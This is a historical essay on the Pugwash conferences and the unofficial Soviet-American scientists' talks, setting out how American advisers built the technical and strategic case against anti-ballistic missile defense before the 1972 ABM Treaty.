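# Pugwash and the Soviet-American scientists' talks on missile defense before the 1972 ABM Treaty

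## Missile defense, the 1972 treaty and how the Pugwash meetings worked

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) between the United States and the Soviet Union banned nearly all defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. During the preceding eight years, American scientists had told Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings that such defenses would intensify the arms race. Several of those Soviet scientists had access to their country's leaders, and the Soviet government eventually accepted strict limits on a weapon it had been building around its own capital. Historians and former participants disagree over how much the talks contributed to the treaty. Any influence they had depended partly on who attended, at whose request, and whether arguments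 made there could reach the people who made decisions.

### The weapons and the treaty

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. A flight between the Soviet Union and the United States takes about half an hour, and the engines burn for only the first few minutes. After that the warhead coasts through space like a thrown stone, so a radar that tracks it for a short time can predict where it will land.

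Missile defense means destroying ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight, which is possible in principle because their paths are predictable. In the 1960s it meant an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, in which large radars detected the approaching warheads, computers calculated their paths, and interceptor missiles flew up to meet them. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not count on a direct hit.

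Both governments relied mainly on deterrence for their safety, threatening to answer a nuclear attack in kind. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the attack to retaliate with devastating force, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, each with one warhead, and loses 900 of them in a surprise attack. It can still destroy the attacker's main cities with the remaining 100, and an attacker who knows this has little reason to begin. Now suppose the attacker also has an ABM system able to stop 100 warheads. The system would achieve little against a full salvo of 1,000, but it might, on paper, stop all 100 survivors. A defensive weapon could therefore look threatening to the other side, and American scientists came to argue that the natural reply would be to build more missiles.

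In the ABM Treaty, each government promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles. Each could keep two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Both also agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, without inspectors on the other's territory. Both countries had more than a thousand ICBMs by then, so 100 or 200 interceptors could not have blunted a full attack.

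A July 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but closed that site in 1976. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists or hostile smaller states, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

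Diplomats negotiated the treaty in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. Such official diplomacy is often called track one. Track two means unofficial talks between people from rival countries who do not represent their governments. The scientists' meetings were track two, though "unofficial" describes the Soviet side only loosely.

### From a manifesto to a standing conference

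On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. Eleven scientists had signed it, among them Albert Einstein, who had died that April. It asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that the hydrogen bomb had prompted the signatories to act. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who helped to organize the meeting, recalled in a memoir for fellow physicists (Rotblat 2001) that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations under Stalin, and that preparations for a joint conference began soon after Stalin's death in March 1953.

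One of the signatories, Leopold Infeld, came from Poland, but none came from the Soviet Union. Fabian Lüscher's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020) explains why. Russell had sent a draft to one Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who sent a cautiously friendly reply and asked for a meeting to edit the text. The meeting never took place. The Presidium of the party's Central Committee, the highest political body in the country, had approved Skobeltsyn's reply beforehand.

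The conference met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist who had an estate there, paid for it. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended. At the time, the name "Pugwash" came to mean the series of conferences that followed, the national groups that prepared for them, and the small Continuing Committee that ran it all.

Pugwash had no members in the ordinary sense. The Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and people invited one year were not guaranteed another invitation. A "Pugwashite" was anyone who had been to at least one conference. Kraft and Sachse call the enterprise avowedly elitist. Its founders intended this, because they wanted to reach governments and had little interest in recruiting a mass movement. Pugwash held conferences once or twice a year, and by the tenth,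 in London in 1962, scientists from twenty-five countries had taken part.

From 1961 the conferences regularly divided into working groups, so that fewer people could discuss a technical problem in detail. Pugwash (1963) reported in its October newsletter on a group that had studied the spread of nuclear weapons. The group recommended that the major powers send their nuclear materials abroad through the International Atomic Energy Agency and no longer under separate deals with individual countries. Participants then took such conclusions home to officials they knew, as discreetly as they could. The conferences also ended with public statements, which caused most of the trouble described below.

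Rotblat, the first secretary-general, liked to say that the scientists came "representing nobody but ourselves." The founders claimed that scientists shared a common language, were trained to weigh evidence, and could set aside national loyalties during a discussion. Kraft and Sachse treat these claims as myths, though useful ones, since they gave people from hostile countries a reason to meet. They found that participants never stopped posturing along bloc lines during the meetings.

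### What the Soviet scientists could say

Lüscher's research in the archives of the Soviet Pugwash Committee shows that the Soviet participants were closely supervised. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, party member since 1932 and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet group until 1962. The Central Committee's Presidium approved the delegates. One of the four Soviet delegates in Nova Scotia, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also watched the meeting for the KGB. He continued to attend later meetings.

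Before each conference the Soviet delegates received written directives. Those for the second meeting, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in the spring of 1958, ran to twelve pages and covered almost every turn the discussion might take. The delegates were to win support for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to nuclear tests, and to remind everyone of the Sputnik satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the previous October on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. At the third meeting, in Austria that September, they were to get the conference to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East. In 1959 they were to refute Western objections that nobody could verify a test ban.

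Moscow was interested in Pugwash mainly for publicity. In August 1957, a few weeks after the first conference, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Central Committee that scientists' opinions carried weight with the public and that the party should make use of this. The committee ordered a press campaign and a large conference of Soviet scientists against nuclear weapons, which brought more than 2,000 people together in Moscow within a month. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, reached a similar judgment about the sixth Pugwash conference, which the Soviet Academy hosted in Moscow at the end of 1960. The hosts wanted influential foreigners to see a peaceful country and say so at home, and the Soviet delegates put forward theses that matched the party's guidelines.

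Ideas could still pass through such a channel, because the directives governed only what Soviet delegates said, and each delegation had to report on what it had heard when it got back. In 1959, for example, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist who often wrote to heads of government, sent the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a paper he had written for Pugwash, by way of Topchiev. It proposed accepting nuclear weapons as a fact and stabilizing the threat that each side posed to the other, down to a list of the cities that each might forfeit. No Soviet delegate could have endorsed this, because official Soviet policy was general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing the weapons.

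Topchiev passed the paper to the Central Committee in October 1959 with a summary calling it a "cynical price list of cities." He advised against printing it in the Soviet Union because the editors would have to attack it, which would spoil relations with a valuable contact. Khrushchev did not answer Szilard's letter. Nonetheless, thirteen years before the ABM Treaty, a scientist had given the party leadership an American argument for living with mutual vulnerability. Whether anyone in the Central Committee seriously considered it is unknown.

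The reports have to be read with some suspicion, because Soviet scientists wanted to keep going to Pugwash and had to persuade the party that the trips were worthwhile. They therefore stressed how firmly they had defended the official position and how fiercely the Americans had attacked it. Accounts also varied with their intended readers. The public statement on the 1960 Moscow conference described a cordial and constructive atmosphere, but Lüscher found that the delegation's internal report described quarrels with the Americans from the first day and named Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, as having repeatedly provoked them. Very little evidence survives of the conversations over meals and in corridors, where delegates may have departed from their instructions.

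Some Western participants saw the Soviet delegates' closeness to power as the reason for meeting them. The physicist Victor Weisskopf wrote in his memoirs that Soviet colleagues always represented their government while Western ones spoke for themselves, and that this was an advantage because a remark made to a Soviet academician could quickly reach the country's leaders. At the 1958 conference in Austria, Topchiev read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev, and some of the Westerners took it as proof that the Soviet scientists merely repeated official positions. Topchiev told the Academy afterwards that his delegation had persuaded them that the telegram showed how much influence scientists had on the government, though he had every reason to make that claim to the Academy.

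### Who the Americans were

An American committee, led by the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and later by the physicist Bernard Feld, chose the American participants. No American government agency selected them or gave them directives. They ranged from critics of the government to people who advised it. The advisers matter most for the history of the ABM Treaty, and many of them were connected with the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists Dwight Eisenhower set up in 1957, the year of the first Pugwash conference.

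Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the clearest case. He was on the panel when he went to Lac Beauport in 1958, and when he returned he told the panel and the president that a test ban would not endanger American security. He went to Moscow in 1960, a few weeks after John F. Kennedy's election, and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were ready to work with Kennedy on a test ban. Weeks later he was Kennedy's science adviser. Ruth Adams, another participant, remembered great excitement in Moscow because men who were about to join the new administration had come. In *Reflections 1957-2003*, she named Wiesner, Doty and the economist Walt Rostow among them.

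The same sort of people took part throughout the decade. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* gives the posts of four Americans who made that later trip. Doty had served on the president's advisory panel, Wiesner had chaired it, and Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, was a member at the time. Jack Ruina of MIT had directed the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that worked for the Pentagon.

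Scientists who could reach officials did not always persuade them. Paul Rubinson, in his chapter on the American group in the same volume as Lüscher's, writes that Rabinowitch visited Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, in March 1960 to win his support for the conferences, but Kistiakowsky doubted their value. The group fared better under Kennedy. Rubinson places the peak of its influence around August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground nuclear tests. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his own efforts for that treaty. He was recalling his own success 24 years later, but he had been Kennedy's science adviser at the time.

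By 1963, the American delegates could say what they believed but could only hope that someone in Washington would care. Soviet academicians could say little that Moscow had not already approved, though their reports routinely went to the Central Committee.

### Suspicion in Washington

Many American politicians correctly assumed that the Soviet side was using the conferences, but they also believed that the Western scientists were its dupes. In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who chaired the Internal Security Subcommittee, published a staff study claiming that trained communist debaters outmaneuvered naive Westerners at the meetings. Its evidence, by Rubinson's account, consisted of favorable articles about Pugwash in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. Eaton gave the critics better material by publicly praising the Soviet Union and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.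 In the early 1960s the American group stopped taking his money, and then had trouble finding other funds. In June 1963 Feld wrote, "We have, at present, practically no funds at hand."

Some scientists also had doubts. Rabinowitch surveyed colleagues about the conferences, and sixty-six members of the US National Academy of Sciences replied. Thirteen of them opposed the meetings, because they distrusted Soviet intentions or thought scientists unfit to discuss disarmament. Rotblat was pleased with the results of his own survey of British scientists, in which 48 percent were in favor, 27 percent against and 25 percent indifferent.

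Dodd's study did little damage while Kennedy was in office, but Lyndon Johnson was warier. In September 1964 Doty and Wiesner cabled the White House from a Pugwash conference at Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia, to ask for the customary presidential greeting. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused. In a note, a State Department official attributed the refusal to criticism in Congress in an election year. The conference then made matters worse by issuing a press release about a working group that had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior specialist on the Soviet Union, told Feld that the meeting had been a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies." Feld answered that talking to some of the best minds in Eastern Europe was worth a small propaganda gain for Moscow.

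The State Department stayed in contact with the American participants. British diplomats learned in 1965 that it briefed them discreetly but sent no official representative, so that it could disown a conference that went badly. Some Europeans, meanwhile, thought the American group was a tool of Washington. When newspapers revealed in 1967 that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly funded many private organizations, Feld and his colleagues worried much more about being linked to the agency than they ever had about being linked to communism. Feld could at least say that the agency's front foundations had rejected his requests for money.

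Later critics have repeated the charge that scientists who campaigned for arms control unknowingly served Soviet foreign policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, accept that the Soviet Union tried hard to sway Western debates about peace and disarmament, but find it far from clear that the effort changed anyone's policy. They are nearly as cautious about crediting Pugwash with beneficial influence, because many of the relevant papers remain secret and people who use an informal channel seldom leave a full record of what passed through it. The directives that Lüscher found do show that Soviet leaders valued Pugwash as a platform and kept funding Soviet participation, whatever else their scientists may have gained from it.

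### A smaller group

The Pugwash conferences had grown large by 1960, when about seventy-five scientists from fifteen countries came to Moscow. It was hard for American and Soviet experts to speak freely about their own countries' missiles in a group that size, which also had to draft a public statement whose wording either government might attack. The bilateral group that grew out of the Moscow conference was meant to give them a better setting.

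Lüscher traces the idea back two years to Szilard, who suggested at a hotel in Lac Beauport, Quebec, in the spring of 1958 that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should meet unofficially to talk about disarmament. Topchiev liked the proposal. In June, together with Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear program, and Efim Slavskii, the minister responsible for it, he put it to Khrushchev. The Presidium of the Central Committee agreed on 17 June, but no meeting took place that year.

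Szilard tried again in 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting collapsed. On 31 August Topchiev wrote that the Academy would be glad to act as host. The correspondence of that September between Szilard and Foster (1960) shows that the Americans were organizing, with a steering committee of four, and that Szilard was leaving the practical arrangements to others. William Foster, to whom Szilard sent copies of the letters, was then vice president of a chemical company and a year later became the first director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Before the end of 1960 Szilard, who was seriously ill, had handed the correspondence with Topchiev over to Doty.

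The Americans and the Soviets held their separate meeting in Moscow directly after the conference. In their report, the Soviet scientists said the talk had been candid and the new channel was worth having, and they assured the party that they had kept to its line. Two of them, Vasilii Emelyanov and Evgenii Fedorov, feared that the American government and press would interfere.

Turning one meeting into a standing group took more than three years. The group's official name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but its members called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. It is referred to here as the Study Group. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, Richard Leghorn and then Donald Brennan led the first efforts to organize it, in 1961 and 1962. Doty took over in 1963, the year the Ford Foundation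 agreed to fund it. When the American Pugwash committee had asked Ford for a grant after the Moscow conference, the foundation's representatives had apparently said that they would prefer more "reliable" people in charge than Rabinowitch, and had mentioned Doty, whom the Soviet report singled out as a troublemaker. Doty chaired the Study Group until it ended in 1975.

The new arrangement differed from a Pugwash conference chiefly in that its sessions were off the record and only the two countries with large missile forces had to take part. This suited a subject like ABM systems, on which French or Indian physicists might have views but their governments had no decision to make. Richard Garwin, a physicist who belonged to the group, recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that in Moscow it used to meet in the Presidium of the Soviet Academy. That setting hardly suggests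 a private gathering, and the Academy and the party still chose the Soviet members.

Topchiev died in December 1962, before the Study Group first met. After a short interval the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, also a vice president of the Soviet Academy, became head of the Soviet Pugwash group and Doty's counterpart. He secured the Academy's cooperation. The Study Group opened its first session on 7 June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with missile defense among its subjects.

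## Why American scientists came to oppose missile defense, 1958–1968

When the Study Group met in June 1964, its American members brought a case against missile defense that government advisers had been developing for about six years. The technical argument was that an attacker could defeat any ABM system that engineers knew how to build. The strategic argument was that a country that built such a system would make both sides less safe. The advisers argued that even a system that could not work was dangerous, because military planners on the other side would have to assume it might work.

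### Finding and destroying a warhead

In 1955 the US Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether one missile could shoot down another. Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the Pentagon's research and engineering, recalled in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970) that the engineers took the task to be hitting a "bullet with a bullet," one large warhead at a time, and judged it feasible. The Army began work on its first system, Nike-Zeus, late in 1956.

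Such a system has perhaps fifteen minutes from the first radar contact to steer a nuclear-armed interceptor to the approaching warhead. The explosion does its damage differently at different altitudes. In space there is no air to carry a blast wave, but X-rays travel freely and can heat the warhead's skin so suddenly that the resulting shock wrecks it. Lower down, the air absorbs the X-rays, so the interceptor has to come closer and rely on neutrons and blast.

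Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961, repeatedly refused to deploy Nike-Zeus and in 1963 started Nike-X in its place. Spinardi's *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010) describes two main advances in the new system. Nike-X had two layers of interceptors, a long-range missile that could reach warheads up to 100 miles high and a very fast short-range missile, Sprint, for warheads that got through. Its radars steered their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so they could follow many more objects at once. Both changes addressed a problem that the engineers of 1955 had left out.

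### How an attacker could defeat it

Early in 1958 a committee in the office of the secretary of defense considered how an attacker might get past a missile defense. According to York, it listed decoys, chaff, fuel tank fragments, warheads that reflect less radar, nuclear blackout and multiple warheads. Such devices became known as penetration aids.

Decoys work because space has no air to slow a light object. A balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path, and a radar may be unable to tell which is which. Chaff, a cloud of thin metal wires, reflects radar so strongly that it can hide a warhead inside it. The attacker can also break up the rocket's empty fuel tank and let the pieces fly alongside the warhead.

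When these objects enter the atmosphere, air slows the light ones first. A defender who waits for this can identify the warhead but then has only seconds left, and an interceptor launched that late, as Sprint was designed to be, can protect only the area around its own base. A defender who fires earlier can protect a much larger region but may waste interceptors on balloons. Heavier decoys are hard to tell from the warhead until nearly the last moment, but an attacker can carry fewer of them.

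The defender depends on radar to track incoming warheads, and blackout interrupts that tracking. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons loose from the surrounding air. These electrons absorb and bend radar waves, so for a time the radar cannot follow anything behind that patch of sky. An attacker can explode the first warhead to cause a blackout, and the defender's own nuclear interceptors can also cause one.

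Finally, the attacker can send more warheads than the defense can handle. In "National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban" (*Scientific American*, October 1964), York and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, explained why numbers favored the offense. The defenders won the Battle of Britain by shooting down about 10 percent of the attacking force on each raid, because a bomber and its crew delivered, on average, only about ten loads of high explosive before being shot down. With hydrogen bombs, one delivery per target is enough. An attacker with ten missiles for every important target could lose 90 percent of them and still, on average, land one on each.

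This arithmetic slightly overstates the offense's success. If ten warheads are aimed at each target and each warhead has an independent one-in-ten chance of arriving, about a third of the targets escape. Few people would call a defense successful if the other two-thirds were destroyed.

Wiesner and York pointed out other handicaps for the defender. Because the attacker chooses when to strike, the defender must be ready to fire within minutes at any time for years. The attacker can also concentrate on a few targets or destroy the radars first. Above all, the defender starts late, because nobody can design a defense before learning something about the weapon it has to stop. In the early 1950s the United States began building a continental air defense against bombers. By the time it was nearing completion, Soviet missiles could destroy its control centers and clear the way for the bombers. Nike-Zeus,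 designed to stop the missiles of the early 1960s, would not have been fully deployed until around 1970.

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin updated the technical case against missile defense in *Scientific American* in March 1968, six months after the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a limited ABM system directed at China. Bethe had headed the theoretical division of the wartime bomb project, and Garwin had helped develop the hydrogen bomb (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). Using only unclassified information, they explained how an enemy could cheaply weaken an ABM system with decoys, chaff, radar jammers and blackout. They also made the political argument in terms a general reader could follow.

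The claim that warheads were cheaper to add than interceptors rested partly on geography. If 50 cities each had their own short-range interceptors and the attacker added ten warheads, all ten could be aimed at any one city. The defender would therefore need ten more interceptors at every city, or 500 in all, with the radars and computers to direct them. Long-range interceptors ease the problem because each covers more ground, but they are the easiest to fool with decoys. The attacker may not need new rockets if the old ones can carry extra warheads.

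### A view formed among advisers

These arguments took shape inside the American government. York traces the list of penetration aids to the Pentagon in 1958, and the scientists who advised the White House were beginning to doubt missile defense on broader grounds. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, names Wiesner, York and Bethe among the first members of the President's Science Advisory Committee and quotes Wiesner's explanation of his doubts. Wiesner had been staff director of the Gaither study, a review of civil defense and nuclear strategy that Eisenhower received in 1957. The study convinced him that no defense effort of any size could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match American spending. His objection therefore applied to any interceptor, since the Soviet Union would have answered a better one with a larger or cleverer attack.

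Other official studies were narrower. In July 1959 the Pentagon ordered its Weapons Systems Evaluation Group to compare the costs of various levels of missile defense and to assume that the system would meet its design specifications. The group warned that its results could indicate how to use a defense, "not whether it should be employed." The president's advisers did consider whether to deploy one. An index of declassified documents, *Cold War/World War III (1945-1992)*, lists a memorandum of 21 October 1961 in which one of their panels again advised against deploying Nike-Zeus.

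By January 1964 the Pentagon was weighing possible American spending on shelters, missile defense and bomber defense against the attacks that the Soviet Union might mount in reply. This comparison, made in *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, was the one most important to Wiesner's argument. According to Spinardi, such comparisons suggested that civil defense and helping American weapons penetrate Soviet defenses would save more American lives per dollar than missile defense. McNamara used this finding, along with the risks of early obsolescence and an arms race, to resist the Army's push for missile defense.

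The advisers were never unanimous. Edward Teller, who had pioneered the hydrogen bomb, told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that an effective missile defense could upset the strategic balance, as Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported. Wiesner and York would have agreed with that, but Teller concluded that the United States should not accept a test ban that hindered its own work on missile defense. Wiesner and York replied that the nuclear warheads for interceptors had long been ready and that the unsolved problems lay in radar, computing and guidance, which needed no nuclear tests. The American scientists later presented their Soviet colleagues with the view of one influential group of advisers, which other well-informed people rejected.

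### Two claims about stability

The strategic case against missile defense contained two claims, which participants often conflated. The first concerned arms-race stability, meaning that neither side has reason to add weapons in response to the other. The second concerned crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

The claim that an ABM system undermines arms-race stability depends on several premises. Each government must insist on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and must judge that ability against the other side's defenses. Its planners must be cautious enough to assume those defenses will work well. Extra warheads must cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, or the side that adds warheads will fall further behind. If these premises hold, building a defense leads the other side to add offensive weapons and leaves the builder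 no safer. This is true even if the defense doesn't work, as long as the other side's planners can't be sure it will fail.

The American response to the Moscow ABM system partly supports the premise about cautious planners. Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now* quotes a May 1966 memorandum by Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff, who thought that a "very small number of missiles" with chaff and decoys could probably overwhelm the system. Yet by early 1968 the Strategic Air Command had aimed more than 100 Minuteman ICBMs, over a tenth of the ICBM force, at Soviet ABM sites. The Air Force did not trust penetration aids enough to free those missiles for other targets. This change in targeting does not by itself show that the Moscow system caused the United States to build anything.

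The argument about crisis stability depends on different premises. It assumes that a first strike could destroy much of the other side's force, that the defense would cope better with the ragged retaliation that followed than with a full attack, and that leaders would trust the defense enough to act on it when they thought war was close. Wiesner and York wrote that an airtight defense in the hands of one country alone would cancel the other's deterrent and expose it to an attack it could not answer. They doubted that anyone could build such a defense, so their technical argument weakened this part of their strategic one.

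They also thought that active defense would lead to shelters. If interceptors protected the cities, an attacker could explode bombs on the ground outside the defended areas and kill people in the cities with radioactive fallout. The defender would then want fallout shelters, and later blast shelters. The other side would have to consider whether a country moving its population underground was preparing to strike first.

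Laurence Martin, a professor of war studies at King's College London, questioned the claim about crises in a paper for the Atlantic Institute's *Conference on the Political Implications of Ballistic Missile Defence* (1968). He argued that neither the systems then under construction nor much thicker versions would let a superpower strike with anything like impunity, though he allowed that even a partial defense might affect leaders' nerve during a confrontation. He also complained that the public debate confused the defense of cities with the defense of missile silos. Interceptors around silos help a retaliatory force survive, which makes a first strike less attractive. They are also easier to justify technically, because saving only half the targets is useful when defending silos but a failure by most people's standards when defending cities.

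### A worked example

The effect of a defense depends heavily on the size of the force it faces. In a hypothetical case, a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and a first strike destroys 70 of them. The attacker has 100 interceptors, each of which can engage one warhead and has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. When the country retaliates with its 30 surviving missiles, the attacker fires one interceptor at each warhead and stops about 24, so about 6 arrive.

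If the country instead has 1,000 missiles and the first strike destroys the same proportion, 300 survive. The 100 interceptors can engage only 100 of those and stop about 80, so the other 220 reach their targets.

| | Small force | Large force |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles before the first strike | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missiles that survive it | 30 | 300 |
| Warheads stopped by the defense | 24 | 80 |
| Warheads that arrive | 6 | 220 |
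| Share of survivors that arrive | 20% | 73% |

The small force could fare worse, because a defender with 100 interceptors for 30 warheads could fire three at each. If the three shots were independent, a warhead would get past all of them with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, and most likely none of the 30 would arrive. Real shots would not be fully independent, since a decoy that fooled one interceptor might well fool the next.

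A thin defense that would barely protect an attacker from retaliation by a large nuclear force could cancel out a minimum deterrent, meaning a small force kept only to retaliate. This gave anyone interested in disarmament a reason to worry about ABM systems. Two countries with thousands of warheads might tolerate some defenses, but they could not safely reduce to a few dozen missiles each while those defenses remained.

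The figures also show how an arms race might start. To land 30 warheads again, the small force would need 110 surviving missiles, and so about 367 before the first strike, nearly four times as many as it has. The large force would also need about 267 more missiles to land 300 warheads again, an increase of about a quarter.

In the same example, a frightened leader facing the small force in a crisis might see a reason to strike first. If the leader waits and the small force launches all 100 missiles, about 20 warheads get through, compared with 6 or none after a successful first strike. Against the large force, about 920 get through if the leader waits and about 220 after a successful first strike, and either number would destroy every major city.

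### How ABM systems and MIRV drove each other

Putting more warheads on each missile is a cheaper response to a defense than building more missiles. In the example, four warheads on each of the 30 surviving missiles would make 120 in all. The defense would stop 80, and 40 would get through, more than arrived before there was any defense.

American designers developed this reply in stages. York told the senators that until about 1960, the people building offensive missiles did not take defense very seriously. Progress on Nike-Zeus and signs of a large Soviet program changed their minds. They first planned to send several warheads and some light decoys toward one target area by different paths. Soon afterward they learned to aim each warhead on a missile at its own target. Engineers call these warheads multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs.

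York believed that Soviet progress on missile defense by 1965 led the United States to decide to deploy missiles with multiple warheads. In 1969, officials said that the Soviet Union had about 70 interceptors, all around Moscow. York estimated that the American response would add some 5,000 warheads to those aimed at the Soviet Union. Even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead, about 4,930 of the additional warheads would remain. He called the Moscow deployment "one of history's most counter-productive moves." By then the Soviet Union was testing multiple warheads on its large SS-9 missile, and York saw the cycle of action and reaction as complete when the Nixon administration cited those tests as a reason to defend American silos with ABM interceptors.

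MIRV also made the crisis problem worse. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several silos, so the side that fires first may destroy more missiles than it uses. York calculated that tripling a warhead's accuracy was worth a 25-fold increase in yield against a silo. He feared that both sides would respond by preparing to launch as soon as their radars indicated an attack, leaving the decision to a computer or to a president with only minutes to think.

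He thought a thin defense against China would not avoid the problem. China might aim all of its 50 or 100 missiles at one small part of the United States, and since an interceptor covers only a limited area, a serious defense would need thousands of them spread across the country. A cautious Soviet planner would then want more warheads than the United States had interceptors, so a defense against 100 Chinese missiles could cause a large increase in a Soviet force that already had more than 1,000 warheads.

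York's history complicates the argument that Soviet missile defenses led the United States to develop MIRV. The Soviet ABM system gave the United States a strong public reason for MIRV, but York said that the early work owed little to Soviet provocation. American offensive designers were mostly competing with American defensive designers, and he thought that aiming warheads separately appealed to them partly as a chance to show off their technical skill. Both countries also went on deploying MIRV after the ABM Treaty had removed the defenses that were supposed to require it.

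### The case for defending people

Donald Brennan, who had led early efforts to organize the Study Group, became one of the best-known advocates of missile defense in the United States. He knew the arms controllers' reasoning firsthand and, like them, favored negotiating with the Soviet Union. But in *For the ABM*, Brennan (1969) wanted far larger defenses than the government was proposing, designed to protect people. He thought guarding missiles that threatened Soviet civilians was the wrong use of the technology. He argued that both countries should spend their money on defenses and stop enlarging their offensive forces.

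Brennan's moral premise was that "we should prefer live Americans to dead Russians." The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*, an advocacy piece, quotes the line as an answer to a policy that deliberately leaves a government's own citizens exposed. Brennan expected Soviet leaders likewise to prefer live Russians to dead Americans, and saw in this a common interest the two governments could build on.

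Wiesner and York would see the worked example as a deterrent reduced from 30 warheads to 6, while Brennan would see it as 24 explosions prevented. His proposal is consistent as long as both sides limit their offensive forces, because a defense that is hopeless against 1,000 missiles may do well against 100. It is weakest during the transition. If one country's defense matures first, the other has a strong incentive to add missiles, and the bargain may collapse before it makes either country safer.

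Some supporters of deployment distrusted mutual restraint. That October, the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) published an article pointing out that a Soviet government trying to catch up would naturally want the Americans to postpone their defenses while it enlarged its offensive forces. The author saw "no evidence of Soviet restraint in any field." The scientists' argument assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a secure deterrent and would stop building up its forces when it had one. In a paper for the Atlantic Institute, Martin asked whether anyone could be sure of that, since Soviet planners might have different ideas about how to threaten and fight a war.

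### What evidence could settle

Several of these disputes were about facts. Engineers could test whether a radar distinguished warheads from decoys, at least for decoys they knew about. Economists could estimate the cost of an interceptor and of the warhead that would offset it, although Martin found in 1968 that the relative costs were still hotly disputed. Whether Soviet leaders would answer an American defense with more missiles was also a factual question, but the evidence was in Moscow.

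Even the technical estimates were less certain than they looked. Wiesner, a leading opponent of the system, told a reporter in 1969 that analysts lacked vital data on both the attacking missiles and the interceptors. "So we just pick some numbers that seem rational," he said. Analysts then used the numbers, he said in Time's *The ABM*, to make whatever point suited them. His admission applies to the opponents' calculations as much as to anyone's.

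Even perfect data would not have settled some other disagreements. Brennan thought it wrong in itself to base security on threatening to kill civilians. His opponents could reply that the threat was tolerable if it prevented war, and that a defense that made war more likely might not save lives. If a war would kill 100 million Americans, as Wiesner and York thought possible in 1964, and a defense would halve that number, the defense would lower the expected deaths only if it less than doubled the chance of war. Nobody could measure that chance, so each side relied on its own judgment of Soviet intentions and of how leaders behave under pressure.

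The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1969) wrote in *The Politics of ABM* that supporters of ABM systems had mostly been firm believers in deterrence but were now attacking it, while opponents, many of them on the left and once skeptical of deterrence, had become devoted to it. The switch suggests that some of those involved formed their view of the weapon before their view of deterrence.

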